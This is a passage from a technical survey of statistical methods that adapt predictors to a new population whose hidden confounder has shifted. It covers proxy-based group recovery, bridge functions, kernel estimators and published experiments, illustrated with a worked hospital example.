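2. Decompose A⁻¹B to find p(W | U), here 0.8 and 0.2.
3. Find p(u | x) from p(W | x), which is an average of the group distributions p(W | u). At X = 1, 38.5% of patients have W = 1, and 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.385 gives a probability of 0.31 for group 1.
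4. Find the ratios q(u)/p(u) from the target features, as before. They are 9 and 1/9.
5. Find p(y | x, u) from p(y | x, w). At X = 1, group 1 makes up 64% of the patients with W = 1 and 10% of those with W = 0. The complication rates in these two sets are 0.684 and 0.36. The only group risks that produce both rates are 0.9 and 0.3.
6. Put the results into the reweighting formula, which again gives 0.884.

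The concept appears only in steps 1 and 2, and the proxy appears only in steps 1 to 3 and step 5, so Hospital Q does not need to collect either.

The eigenvectors are not labeled by group. We have recovered a group in which W = 1 for 80% of patients, but we cannot tell from the calculation that this is the low-income group. This does not affect the prediction, because the reweighting formula sums over all groups and the order of the terms does not matter. The labels only have to be consistent from step to step, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ensure by deriving every later distribution from the same p(W | U).

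The result extends to continuous X and W, with U still discrete. Functions replace the rows of S, and the analyst must estimate whole probability densities before decomposing them. The main new condition is that the densities differ enough between groups. This condition is weak in theory, but densities are difficult to estimate with more than a few variables.

### Simulations with known groups

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each. Each case comes from one of two groups and has two continuous features, a concept made up of three binary items, a binary proxy and a binary outcome. Group 1 makes up 10% of the source and between 10% and 90% of the target. They designed the simulation so that the source model would fail, so it can show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

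To test the six-step algorithm, the cases were sorted into two clusters by their features, and each case's cluster was used as X. When group 1 made up 90% of the target, the unadapted source predictor had a root-mean-square error of 0.194 relative to the true q(Y | X). The algorithm reduced the error to 0.056. A predictor estimated from target labels had an error of 0.004.

For the original continuous features, an autoencoder replaced the matrix calculation. One neural network, the encoder, estimates each case's group from its observed variables, and a second, the decoder, reconstructs those variables from the group. In the structured version, the decoder follows the causal graph, reconstructing Y from C and U, C from X and U, and X and W from U alone. The unstructured version reconstructs all of them from U alone. After training, ordinary classifiers estimate the parts of the reweighting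 formula from the inferred groups.

The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with Y = 1 above a random case with Y = 0. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows averages over ten training runs, again with group 1 making up 90% of the target.

| Method | AUROC in the target |
|---|---|
| Source model without adaptation (ERM) | 0.686 |
| Covariate-shift weights | 0.327 |
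| Label-shift weights from the true outcome rates | 0.685 |
| Label-shift weights from black-box shift estimation | 0.679 |
| Reweighting, unstructured autoencoder | 0.673 |
| Reweighting, structured autoencoder | 0.813 |
| Reweighting, oracle with the true U in the source | 0.917 |
| Oracle trained on target labels | 0.919 |

The oracle, which reweights with the true U, nearly matches a model trained on target labels, so the reweighting formula loses almost no performance. The structured autoencoder closes about 55% of the gap between the unadapted model and the oracle, and the rest comes from errors in recovering the groups. Both versions of the autoencoder had the same data, so the unstructured version's failure suggests that much of the structured version's gain comes from the assumed graph.

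Covariate-shift weighting ranked cases worse than chance, yet its accuracy in the target was 0.920, higher than the structured autoencoder's 0.892. This is probably because most target cases have the same outcome, so a model can be right most of the time without ranking cases well. Someone comparing the two methods on accuracy alone would therefore have chosen covariate-shift weighting, one of the corrections that the algebra in section 1 rules out.

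The continuous version of the eigendecomposition, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call the spectral approach, depended heavily on the quality of the proxy. They tested three levels of noise, at which W matched the true group in about 84%, 98% and 99.9% of cases. At the two lower levels of noise, the spectral approach reduced the damage from the shift. At 84%, which would be good accuracy for a proxy for income, it did worse than the unadapted source model and about as well as its own version without reweighting. Its density estimates also benefited from functions centred on the true group means, which would not be known in practice. The autoencoder was less sensitive to noise in W.

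However, the autoencoder has a weaker theoretical basis. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gave it ten possible groups when there were two, and report that more categories worked better. A two-valued proxy cannot have ten linearly independent distributions, so the identification argument does not apply to the model they fitted. They also found that the results depended on several preprocessing and training choices. An analyst without target labels could not directly check how those choices affect performance in the target.

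### High-dimensional features

An autoencoder that reconstructs X must use U to describe X as fully as possible. If X is an image, representing the background or lighting in U may help reconstruction the most, even if neither is related to the confounder.

Walker, Gretton and Sahani (2023), in *Prediction under Latent Subgroup Shifts with High-Dimensional Observations*, avoid this problem by never modelling how U generates X. They use Bayes' rule to replace p(x | u) with

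p̂(x) f(u | x) / F(u)

Here p̂(x) gives equal weight to each x in the data, f is a neural network that estimates group probabilities from x, and F(u) is the average of f(u | x) over the data. They treat W the same way and keep ordinary models for C and Y. The network then doesn't need to represent details of X that are unrelated to the other variables. Walker and colleagues call this a partial recognition-parametrised model.

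They fit it to the source data by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each case's group probabilities and updating the model to fit them. To adapt, they run the same procedure on the target features with everything fixed except the group shares. The prediction sums over the concept as well as the groups:

q(y | x) = Σ_{u,c} p(y | c, u) p(c | x, u) q(u | x)

In Walker and colleagues' first experiment, group 1 makes up 90% of the source data but only 10% of the target data. Two features depend on the group, and every other feature is 10 or −10 with equal probability. As they added more of these random features, the accuracy of the structured autoencoder fell to that of the unadapted source model, while their own model remained accurate. They chose this design because they expected reconstruction to fail on it, and large random values are an extreme form of irrelevant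 detail. Their model also had the correct number of groups, two, while the autoencoder had five because it did worse with two.

A second experiment used photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Three hidden groups determined the classes from which Walker and colleagues drew the images for X and W. Their model adapted to the shift when it had enough data, but the source model did not adapt however much data it had. They did not include the autoencoder in this comparison. The experiment shows that the method can handle images, but it does not show whether real images come with suitable proxies and concepts, because the groups, concepts and outcomes were simulated.

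### Recovering the groups without a concept

Many datasets have no suitable concept. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses the proxy alone. The method also allows Y to influence X, as when a person's income (Y) affects their health insurance (X), but it requires an assumption about how clearly the features reveal the groups.

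Their starting point is the equation from step 3 of the algorithm:

p(w | x) = Σ_u p(w | u) p(u | x)

The left-hand side can be estimated from data, and the method has to split it into the two factors on the right. A neural network encoder turns x into group probabilities, and a decoder matrix turns those into probabilities for the proxy. Prashant and colleagues train the two together to predict W from X. They choose the number of groups by starting with one and adding more until the prediction of W on held-out data stops improving.

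As the 80% and 90% proxies showed, many such splits fit the data equally well. Each p(W | x) is a weighted average of the group distributions p(W | u), so with three groups all the observed distributions lie in a triangle whose corners are the group distributions. If some x occurs only in group 1, then p(W | x) at that x is the corner for group 1. If every group has such an x, the corners are the most extreme observed distributions, which identifies the right split. If no x occurs in only one group, the corners lie outside the observed points, and the data do not determine where.

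#### Weak overlap and the error bound

Prashant and colleagues state this requirement as an assumption called weak overlap. For some number η above 1/2, every group u must have at least one x with

p(u | x) ≥ η

When η = 1, each group has some x that belongs to it with certainty. Smaller values of η allow some doubt even for the x that most clearly belongs to a group.

They then compare two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on p(X, W). Because the proxy has full rank, the group probabilities in one model must be a fixed linear function of those in the other. Near an x where one group is almost certain, most linear functions would produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Those that remain come close to merely relabelling the groups. After relabelling, the group probabilities in the two models differ by at most a constant times

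(1 − η)/(2η − 1)

The constant depends on the number of groups. With two groups and η above 0.75, the proof gives a constant of 1, so the difference is at most 0.125 at η = 0.9 and about 0.01 at η = 0.99. At η = 0.6 the expression is 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

The bound applies to the source population, and reweighting can magnify a small error there. With weights of 9 and 1/9, source probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 become 0.45 and 0.81 in the target, so a difference of 0.04 grows to 0.36.

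The binary example violates weak overlap because the probability of group 1 is at most 0.31 at any x. As a result, the method assigns all patients with X = 0 to a single group, whichever best-fitting decoder the training selects. Their predicted risk stays at the source value of 0.111, although their true risk in the target is 0.377.

To choose among splits that fit equally well, Prashant and colleagues add a penalty on the decoder, equal to the largest distance from uniform of any group's proxy distribution. This pulls the corners inward until they just enclose the observed distributions, which is where they should be if η = 1. They state that the true decoder then has a smaller penalty than any other decoder that fits, but they prove only that no other has a smaller penalty than the true one. Ties can occur, for example when η = 1 and W = 1 for 60% of one group and 10% of the other. A decoder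 with 70% and 10% fits just as well and has the same penalty, because the 10% group is the farthest from uniform in both decoders. No tie of this kind arises when the proxy is equally accurate in both groups, as in two of their five real datasets.

#### Does having many features help?

Prashant and colleagues argue that weak overlap is plausible when X has many features. They prove that η approaches 1 as the number of features grows, provided that each additional feature adds at least some fixed amount of new information about the group, whatever the earlier features were. The result depends heavily on this condition, which a hundred measurements of the same aspect of a patient's health would not satisfy. The coin flips of Walker and colleagues would not satisfy it either.

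This argument is also in tension with the purpose of the method. Weak overlap requires only a few clear cases in each group, but features that keep adding information will usually make most cases clear. If X almost determines U, the unadapted source model is already close to correct. The method is most useful when each group has some unmistakable members but many patients could belong to either group.

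#### One expert for each group

The second stage of training produces the outcome model. Prashant and colleagues use a mixture of experts, in which several networks each make a prediction and the group probabilities determine how much each one counts:

prediction at x = Σ_u p(u | x) × expert_u(x)

Each expert is meant to estimate the risk in one group. The experts share all layers except the last, so small groups do not need separate networks. At test time, black-box shift estimation estimates the ratio q(u)/p(u) from the target features, and the method uses this ratio to reweight the group probabilities without changing the experts.

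The error bound covers the group probabilities but not the experts. At a single x, the outcome data determine only the weighted average of the experts. At X = 1 in the binary example, any two risks a and b with 0.308a + 0.692b = 0.485 fit the data. Where one group is nearly certain, the average is almost the same as that group's expert, so the outcome data there can train that expert. Elsewhere the method depends on the networks extrapolating correctly. Step 5 of the earlier algorithm avoids this problem because it uses the proxy to separate the risks at every x.

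In the setting Prashant and colleagues describe, the target features are unavailable during training. Their method still needs a batch of those features before it can predict, because it has to estimate the new group shares. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method could also train first and use the target features later, since its source model does not depend on the target either.

A second version of the method uses data from several sources whose group shares differ, with the domain index E replacing the proxy W. Only one source needs labels, as long as it contains every group that occurs in the target.

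### Tests on survey data

Prashant and colleagues tested the proxy version and the several-source version on synthetic data with three groups and on five prediction tasks from a large US household survey. In the survey tasks, they treated a recorded variable, such as disability or state of residence, as hidden. For the three proxy tasks, the minority group made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. For the other two tasks, income and mobility, the training data were mixtures of Californians with residents of Puerto Rico and South Dakota, and 90% of the test data came from Puerto Rico. They chose Puerto Rico and South Dakota because models trained in California did especially badly there.

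The table gives accuracy in the target, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Hidden variable | Proxy or sources | ERM | Best other baseline | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Three groups | One proxy | 0.484 | 0.523 | 0.896 |
| Synthetic | Three groups | Three sources | 0.466 | 0.490 | 0.811 |
| Employment | Disability | Public insurance, independent living | 0.670 | 0.702 | 0.709 |
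| Public health coverage | Age above the mean | Synthetic proxy, 80% accurate | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | New York or California | Synthetic proxy, 95% accurate | 0.552 | 0.562 | 0.658 |
| Income | State or territory | Three sources | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| Same address a year ago | State or territory | Three sources | 0.755 | 0.751 | 0.758 |

Three of the baselines look for a single predictor that does well in every group, and they had the true group labels during training. On the synthetic data they did little better than ERM, as we would expect when the relation between X and Y differs sharply between groups and no single predictor suits them all. The decoder penalty raised accuracy from 0.870 to 0.896 with a proxy and from 0.794 to 0.811 with several sources, but the second gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

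The gains on the survey data are smaller, and they are clearest for commuting and income. On the address task, the method matches ERM. For health coverage, accuracy rises by about three points over the best baseline, but AUROC rises only from 0.736 to 0.742, less than the variation between runs. For employment, accuracy barely improves over the best baseline, but AUROC is 0.718 against 0.671. The employment task is the only one of the three proxy tasks with naturally occurring proxies, so it is the most informative about real applications.

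The comparison with the method of Tsai and colleagues deserves less weight. That method needs both proxies and several sources, and Prashant and colleagues substituted random noise for whichever was missing. They also limited its training data to 5,000 cases on the survey tasks because its memory use grows with the sample, while their own method could use up to 170,000. The comparison shows that their method has a practical advantage in scale and in the data it requires, but not which method is better when both have what they need. The experiments also lack an oracle with the true groups, so we cannot tell how much of the damage from the shift remains after adaptation.

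### Different groups, same prediction

Weak overlap is a condition for recovering the groups, but an analyst may be able to predict without recovering them. As we saw in the binary example, a proxy with W = 1 for 90% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 fits p(W | X) as well as the true values of 80% and 20%. Suppose an analyst without a concept chooses this wrong division and carries out steps 3 to 6. Group 1 then makes up 8.6% of the source instead of 10%, its weight is 10.5 instead of 9, and the risk for group 0 at X = 1 is 0.336 instead of 0.3. The predicted risks are still 0.884 at X = 1 and 0.377 at X = 0.

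The errors cancel because step 5 chooses group risks that reproduce the observed relation between Y and W at each x. Any division that fits the source data in this way gives the same target predictor, provided W is independent of X and Y within each group and both X and W vary enough between groups. Estimating the groups is then unnecessary and often fragile, and bridge functions avoid it.

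## Adapting with bridge functions, without recovering the confounder

A bridge function is a function of the proxy whose average matches the outcome rates in the source. The analyst predicts outcomes in the target by averaging the same function over the proxy values there.

### The bridge equation

Miao and colleagues devised this approach to estimate causal effects, the subject of section 5. In the notation used here, they look for a function h(w, c) that satisfies

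E[Y | c, x] = Σ_w h(w, c) p(w | c, x)

for every x and c. (For a continuous proxy, an integral replaces the sum.) The left-hand side is the mean outcome among source patients with features x and concept c, and p(w | c, x) is the distribution of the proxy among the same patients. Both come from observed data, and U does not appear, so the only unknown is h.

In the binary example, the proxy has two values, so there are two unknowns for each c. There are also two equations, one for each value of X. Among source patients with C = 1, the counts in section 3 give these rates:

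| Source patients with C = 1 | Share with W = 1 | Share with Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.216 | 0.342 |
| X = 1 | 0.385 | 0.517 |

The equations are therefore

0.784 h(0, 1) + 0.216 h(1, 1) = 0.342

0.615 h(0, 1) + 0.385 h(1, 1) = 0.517

and the solution is h(0, 1) = 0.117 and h(1, 1) = 1.158. For patients with C = 0, the same calculation gives −0.05 and 0.575.

Two of these values cannot be probabilities, and they don't need to be, because only the bridge's averages over the proxy have a meaning. Its value at a particular W is not a prediction for patients with that W. In group 1, where W = 1 for 80% of patients, the average at C = 1 is 0.2 × 0.117 + 0.8 × 1.158 = 0.95. In group 0 it is 0.8 × 0.117 + 0.2 × 1.158 = 0.325. These are the true risks in the two groups. The bridge values have to be farther apart than the risks because averaging over a noisy proxy brings them closer together.

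These numbers already appeared in section 3, where the first column of the matrix A⁻¹B was 0.117 and 1.042. Those entries are h(0, 1) and h(1, 1) − h(0, 1). The eigendecomposition also used the second column, which depends on how often each proxy value occurs together with each outcome. That column reveals the groups only if W and Y are independent within each group.

The bridge equation does not use the joint distribution of W and Y, so the proxy W may affect the outcome Y directly. If living in a remote region raises the risk of complications at any income, region can serve as a proxy in the bridge equation but not in the eigendecomposition. Region must still be independent of the records and the concept within each income group.

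When X and W each have k values, the bridge at a given c is a product of two matrices:

h = P(y | X, c) P(W | X, c)⁻¹

P(y | X, c) is a row of outcome rates, and P(W | X, c) is a matrix with one column of proxy probabilities for each x. Miao and colleagues point out that an analyst can check whether P(W | X, c) is invertible, since it involves only observed variables. However, they assume that U also has k values. Invertibility shows that U has at least k values, but does not rule out more.

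### Why the source bridge also works in the target

Tsai and colleagues prove that a bridge learned in the source gives the target predictor:

E_q[Y | x] = Σ_{w,c} h(w, c) q(w, c | x)

The subscript q marks an average in the target. The bridge stays fixed, and the shift enters only through q(w, c | x), which can be estimated from unlabelled target data.

In the binary example, 90% of target patients with X = 1 have C = 1, and 78.4% have W = 1 whether C is 1 or 0. The bridge averages 0.933 for those with C = 1 and 0.440 for those with C = 0. The prediction is therefore 0.9 × 0.933 + 0.1 × 0.440 = 0.884, which equals the true value.

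The proof has four steps:

1. **Split the outcome by group.** Within a group, Y is independent of X once C is known. The mean outcome in the source is therefore Σ_u E_p[Y | c, u] p(u | c, x). Without a concept, the mean outcome within a group would still depend on x.
2. **Split the bridge average by group.** Within a group, W is independent of X and C. The right-hand side of the bridge equation is therefore Σ_u [Σ_w h(w, c) p(w | u)] p(u | c, x).
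3. **Match the groups.** Let g(u) be the difference between E_p[Y | c, u] and Σ_w h(w, c) p(w | u). By the bridge equation, g averages to zero over the groups at every x. Completeness is the assumption that only g = 0 can do this, so the bridge has the right average in every source group.
4. **Move to the target.** Under latent shift, p(w | u) and E[Y | c, u] are the same in both domains. Positivity ensures that step 3 covers every group in the target. Averaging over the target distribution of U and C at a given x then gives the theorem.

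Step 3 is the least obvious. In the example, group 1 makes up 31% of source patients with X = 1 and C = 1, but only 3% of those with X = 0 and C = 1. If the bridge were too high in one group and too low in the other, the errors could cancel at one of these mixes but not at both. If X were unrelated to U, the two mixes would be the same, and a bridge with errors could fit the source perfectly but fail in the target, where the mix is different.

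Tsai and colleagues state completeness as a condition on all values of x and c together. Step 3 requires it to hold at each c separately, which is how Miao and colleagues state it. The full theorem also shows that a bridge learned in the target would have the same group averages as the source bridge. This part of the theorem assumes completeness in the target as well, which the prediction formula does not require.

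The theorem does not require U to be discrete, and the analyst does not have to choose a number of groups. The groups may also have equal risks, which the eigendecomposition does not allow.

### When a bridge exists

For discrete groups, a bridge exists if the proxy distributions p(W | u) are linearly independent, which requires at least as many proxy values as groups. With a two-valued proxy, h has only two values at each c. If there are three groups, those two values can reproduce all three risks only by coincidence.

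If the proxy has more values than there are groups, many bridge functions solve the equation. Within each group, these functions all have the same average, so they give the same target prediction. Miao and colleagues likewise note that the causal effect is identified even when the bridge function h is not unique.

Continuous variables bring a further difficulty. Averaging over a noisy proxy smooths h, and it smooths rapid variation most. To recover h, the analyst has to reverse the smoothing. Miao and colleagues express this with a singular value decomposition, which breaks the outcome rate into components and finds the factor by which the averaging shrinks each one. If a_n is the size of component n and λ_n its shrinkage factor, one of their conditions is

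Σ_n (a_n / λ_n)² < ∞

The condition fails when the outcome depends too strongly on details of U that the proxy blurs.

Their proof that a bridge exists also assumes that the only function of X that averages to zero at every value of W and c is zero itself. This is implausible when X is an image and W is a single number, because an image can contain random noise unrelated to anything else. But a bridge can exist without this assumption. If the groups are discrete, it is enough that the proxy distributions are linearly independent, however complicated X is.

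### Several source domains instead of a concept

Without a concept, the outcome depends on X directly, so X has to enter the bridge. Tsai and colleagues then use several labelled source domains and look for a function h(w, x) that satisfies

E[Y | x, e] = Σ_w h(w, x) p(w | x, e)

for every source domain e. The domain index now does what X did in the concept version. It changes the mix of groups and has no other effect on the proxy or the outcome.

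Suppose a second source hospital joins the binary example, and group 1 makes up 50% of its patients, compared with 10% at the first. The rates at X = 1 are:

| Patients with X = 1 | Share with W = 1 | Share with Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First source, 10% in group 1 | 0.385 | 0.485 |
| Second source, 50% in group 1 | 0.680 | 0.780 |
| Target, 90% in group 1 | 0.784 | unknown |

The two source rows give two equations:

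0.615 h(0, 1) + 0.385 h(1, 1) = 0.485

0.320 h(0, 1) + 0.680 h(1, 1) = 0.780

The solution is h(0, 1) = 0.1 and h(1, 1) = 1.1. Weighting these values by the target's proxy shares gives a prediction of 0.216 × 0.1 + 0.784 × 1.1 = 0.884. At X = 0, the bridge values are −0.033 and 0.633, and the prediction is 0.377. Both predictions match the true values.

With a two-valued proxy, this amounts to drawing a straight line. For a given x, we can plot each hospital's outcome rate against its share of patients with W = 1. Both quantities are linear in the share of group 1, so hospitals that differ only in U lie on one line. Two sources determine the line, and the target's proxy share gives its position on it.

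#### Why one source is not enough

A single source would give one equation for two unknowns. Tsai and colleagues point out that one solution is the ordinary regression of the outcome on the proxy and the features. At the first hospital, the risk at X = 1 is 0.36 for patients with W = 0 and 0.684 for those with W = 1. These risks satisfy the hospital's equation, since 0.615 × 0.36 + 0.385 × 0.684 = 0.485. But averaging them over the target's proxy values gives 0.614 instead of 0.884.

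The regression fails because its values depend on the mix of groups at the first hospital. Among patients with X = 1 and W = 1, group 1 makes up 64% there and 99% in the target. Adding a noisy proxy as a feature therefore does not correct for the shift.

In general, with k hidden groups, the bridge has to reproduce k risks at each x, so the proxy needs at least k values. The sources must also provide at least k linearly independent mixes of the groups at each x. With fewer mixes, a bridge could be right on every source and still wrong for individual groups. Tsai and colleagues' result for several domains assumes these conditions. Section 6 explains why it covers only discrete U.

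#### How different the sources have to be

The sources must also differ enough for the estimates to be reliable. In the example, the prediction at X = 1 equals 1.35 times the outcome rate at the second hospital minus 0.35 times the rate at the first. If group 1 made up 20% of the second hospital instead of 50%, the multipliers would be 3.46 and 2.46. An error of two percentage points in the second hospital's outcome rate would then move the prediction by about seven points instead of about three.

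A weak proxy also magnifies errors. If W = 1 for 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0, the bridge values at X = 1 become −2.4 and 3.6. An error of one percentage point in the target's proxy share then moves the prediction by six points.

### The kernel estimator

With images or many continuous measurements, the analyst cannot write down a small set of equations for each value of c. Tsai and colleagues instead adapt a two-stage regression that *Proximal Causal Learning with Kernels* (Mastouri, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) developed to estimate causal effects.

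A kernel k(w, w′) measures the similarity of two values. It equals the inner product of two feature vectors, φ(w) and φ(w′), which may be infinitely long. The method assumes that the bridge is linear in these features:

h(w, c) = ⟨h, φ(w) ⊗ φ(c)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, and ⊗ forms every product of a feature of w and a feature of c. Because h is linear in φ(w), its average depends on the distribution of W only through the average features

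μ(c, x) = E[φ(W) | c, x]

This is the conditional mean embedding of W. For a two-valued proxy, φ(w) can be a list with a 1 for the observed value and a 0 for the other. The embedding is then the list of the proxy's conditional probabilities, such as (0.615, 0.385).

**Stage 1** estimates the embedding by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It predicts φ(W) from X and C in the source:

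μ̂(c, x) = Σ_i b_i(c, x) φ(w_i)

b(c, x) = (K_X ⊙ K_C + λ₁n₁I)⁻¹ (k_X(x) ⊙ k_C(c))

The matrices K_X and K_C contain the similarities between all pairs of the n₁ source cases. The vectors k_X(x) and k_C(c) contain the similarities between those cases and the new values x and c. Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, I is the identity matrix, and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty.

**Stage 2** estimates the bridge by a second ridge regression, which minimises

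(1/2n₂) Σ_j (y_j − ⟨h, μ̂(c_j, x_j) ⊗ φ(c_j)⟩)² + λ₂‖h‖²

over n₂ source cases. Each case enters with its expected proxy features given c and x, not with its own proxy value. Using the case's own value would produce an ordinary regression on the proxy, which is the mistake that gave 0.614. Economists use a similar two-stage device in instrumental-variable regression.

The minimum has an exact formula, and the estimated bridge is a finite sum of similarities to the source cases:

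ĥ(w, c) = Σ_i Σ_j α_ij k(w_i, w) k(c_j, c)

**The last step** estimates the embedding of W and C together from unlabelled target cases, again by ridge regression on X. If b_k(x) is the weight on target case k, the prediction is

ŷ(x) = Σ_k b_k(x) ĥ(w_k, c_k)

This is roughly a weighted average of the bridge over target cases with features similar to x.

The penalties prevent small errors in the embedding from causing large errors in the bridge. But too strong a penalty flattens h, so it barely responds to the shift. Mastouri and colleagues prove that their estimator converges to the truth as the sample sizes grow, if the bridge belongs to the class of functions the kernel can represent and is the only solution in that class.

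With several source domains, Stage 1 regresses W on X separately in each, and Stage 2 fits a single bridge h(w, x) to all of them. The last step needs only the target embedding of W given X. For classification, Tsai and colleagues fit one bridge per class and predict the class with the highest score.

### The data each version needs

The method's two stages can use separate source samples, as Mastouri and colleagues note for the original method. Stage 1 needs X, C and W, and Stage 2 needs X, C and Y. Hospital P could therefore ask one set of patients where they live and follow up a different set for complications.

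The target sample needs no outcomes, but it must include W and, in the concept version, C as well, whereas the method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues needs only X from the target. Hospital Q would have to record the region and the physician's summary for a sample of its patients. Once the embedding has been estimated, predicting a new patient's outcome requires only X.

Recording the proxy W in the target can make adaptation possible where X alone could not. In one of Tsai and colleagues' simulations, Y equals −X in group 0 and X in group 1. X has the same distribution in both groups, so its distribution in the target doesn't depend on the mix of groups. If s is the share of group 1 in the target, the target predictor is (2s − 1)x. W is close to −1 in group 0 and close to 1 in group 1, so h(w, x) = wx is a bridge. The mean of W in the target is 2s − 1, which is the correct slope.

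The training data came from two sources, in which group 1 made up 10% and 90% of cases, and the test targets fell between these extremes. The bridge method stayed close to the oracle. A single model trained on the pooled sources was expected to predict a nearly flat line, because the two groups' opposite slopes cancel, and its results supported this.

In another version of this simulation, U varies continuously between 0 and 1, the mean outcome is (2U − 1)X, and the proxy has mean 2U − 1. Tsai and colleagues cite this version as evidence that two sources can be enough even for a continuous confounder. But it is an easy case, because wx is still a bridge and only the mean of U affects the prediction.

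### Simulations with a concept

Tsai and colleagues also tested the bridge method on the classification task from section 3, using the noisiest of the three proxies. The method's AUROC and accuracy stayed nearly constant across all targets and close to the oracle's. The unadapted model, the spectral approach and the autoencoder all performed worse as the shift grew.

The bridge method had access to the proxies W and the concepts C in the target. The spectral approach was modified to use the target's proxies too, to make the comparison fairer, but this did not improve its results. Neither rival method was given the target's concepts, so part of the bridge method's better performance may come from the extra data.

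In a second experiment, X was an image of a heart from dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, and U was the heart's angle of rotation. Source angles were mostly small, while target angles were spread evenly between a and 2π radians, for increasing values of a. When a was 4, all target angles but only about 6% of source angles were above 4 radians. The errors of the unadapted model and of the covariate-shift and label-shift corrections grew with a, but the bridge method's error stayed low and nearly matched the oracle's.

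This result says less about hidden confounding than it seems to, because the outcome was

Y = C/4 + sin(U)/20 + noise

At a given C, the angle can change the mean of Y by at most 0.1. An analyst could therefore come close to the target predictor without any proxy by learning Y from C in the source and C from X in the target. None of the comparison methods used the target's concepts, so we can't tell how much the bridge contributed.

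The proxy in this experiment was cos(U) plus noise, which has the same distribution at U and at 2π − U. The term sin(U)/20 has opposite signs at those two angles, so no function of the proxy can reproduce it exactly, but the term is too small to matter here. Rahiminasab and colleagues study proxies with this weakness (section 6).

### Simulations with several sources

For the version without a concept, Tsai and colleagues generated three tasks from the same classification model. Each task had 3,200 training cases from each of three sources and 9,600 from the target. They compared the bridge with thirteen alternatives, including ERM on the pooled sources, other adaptation methods, and methods that train one robust predictor without target data. The table gives the average AUROC over ten runs.

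| Task | Group 0 in the sources | Group 0 in the target | ERM on pooled sources | Best alternative | Bridge | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 90% | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 40%, 50%, 60% | 90% | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 3 | 70%, 80%, 90% | 40% | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

In the first two tasks, the bridge closes a little over half of the gap between the best alternative and the oracle. In the third, it closes about a fifth, and its lead is smaller than the variation between runs. Pooled ERM is already fairly close to the oracle there, so adaptation can improve less on it.

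The target lies outside the range of the sources in all three tasks, so the method has to extrapolate. Every method did better in the second task than in the first, where the sources are farther from the target. The experiments don't test the requirement on the number of domains, since there are three sources and only two groups.

### Chest X-rays

The only test on real records uses chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public database. Tsai and colleagues predicted the "No Finding" label, which indicates whether a radiologist reported no abnormality. X was an embedding (a numerical summary) of the image, and C was an embedding of the radiologist's written report. The proxy was the patient's age, which they expected to correlate with abnormal findings.

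The shift was artificial, created by resampling the records. Every population was half women and half men, but the link between sex and label varied. In the source, 10% of the women and 90% of the men had the label "No Finding". In the most different target, these percentages were reversed. The distribution of images for a given sex and label stayed the same. A model that picks up signs of sex in the image can use them to predict the label in the source, but relying on them makes its predictions worse in that target.

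Adaptation recovered much of the performance of models trained on target labels when it had concepts, one source and 1,000 training cases in each domain. It largely failed with two sources and no concepts, where the adapted model did only slightly better than a model trained on the pooled sources and no better than a bridge model that used the sources alone.

The success with concepts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels were extracted from the same reports whose embeddings served as C. The method was also given the target patients' reports, though not their labels. As with dSprites, a model could learn to predict the label from the report in the source and the report from the image in the target, so the proxy might add little.

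Tsai and colleagues suggest that the version without concepts failed because the sources were too few or too similar given the noise. The shares that define the shift were 10% and 20% in the two sources and up to 90% in the targets, and each source had only 250 training cases. In the binary example, sources with these shares more than tripled an error in the second source's outcome rate.

Age may also be a poor proxy for this shift. Sex cannot be the shifting confounder, since every population is half women and half men. The design does fit a variable U that equals 1 for women without findings and men with findings, and 0 for everyone else. Resampling changes how often each value of U occurs but leaves the distribution of the other variables within each group unchanged, so the latent shift assumption holds.

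But each group then contains equal numbers of women and men, and of patients with and without findings. Even if patients with findings are older on average, the two groups can have the same age distribution. Age carries information about U only if its relation to findings differs between women and men. Age probably also affects how the X-ray looks, which would violate the assumption that the proxy is independent of X within each group.

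## Estimating a causal effect in the new domain from proxies

In section 4, we averaged a bridge function over target patients with the same features, which gave the best prediction for such patients. If we average the same function over the whole target population, we get the interventional distribution for that population, and therefore the effect of changing X.

### Why an unbiased source effect is wrong in the target

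The interventional distribution in the target is

q(y | do(x)) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) q(u)

The risks within each group are the same as in the source, but the weights are the target's group shares. So even an unbiased estimate of p(y | do(x)) from the source would have the wrong weights for the target.

In the binary example, setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the risk by 0.2 in group 0 and by 0.4 in group 1, so U is an effect modifier, meaning that the size of the effect depends on U.

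| Population | Share of group 1 | Risk if X were set to 0 | Risk if X were set to 1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 10% | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Second source | 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Target | 90% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

If the effect were 0.2 in both groups, the two risks would still differ between populations, but the effect would be 0.2 in all of them. *Effect modification in anchored indirect treatment comparisons* (2020) explains that the gap between two populations' effects depends on how strongly the modifiers change the effect and how far the populations differ in them. Here the effect differs by 0.2 between the groups, and the share of group 1 differs by 0.8 between the first source and the target, so the gap between their effects is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

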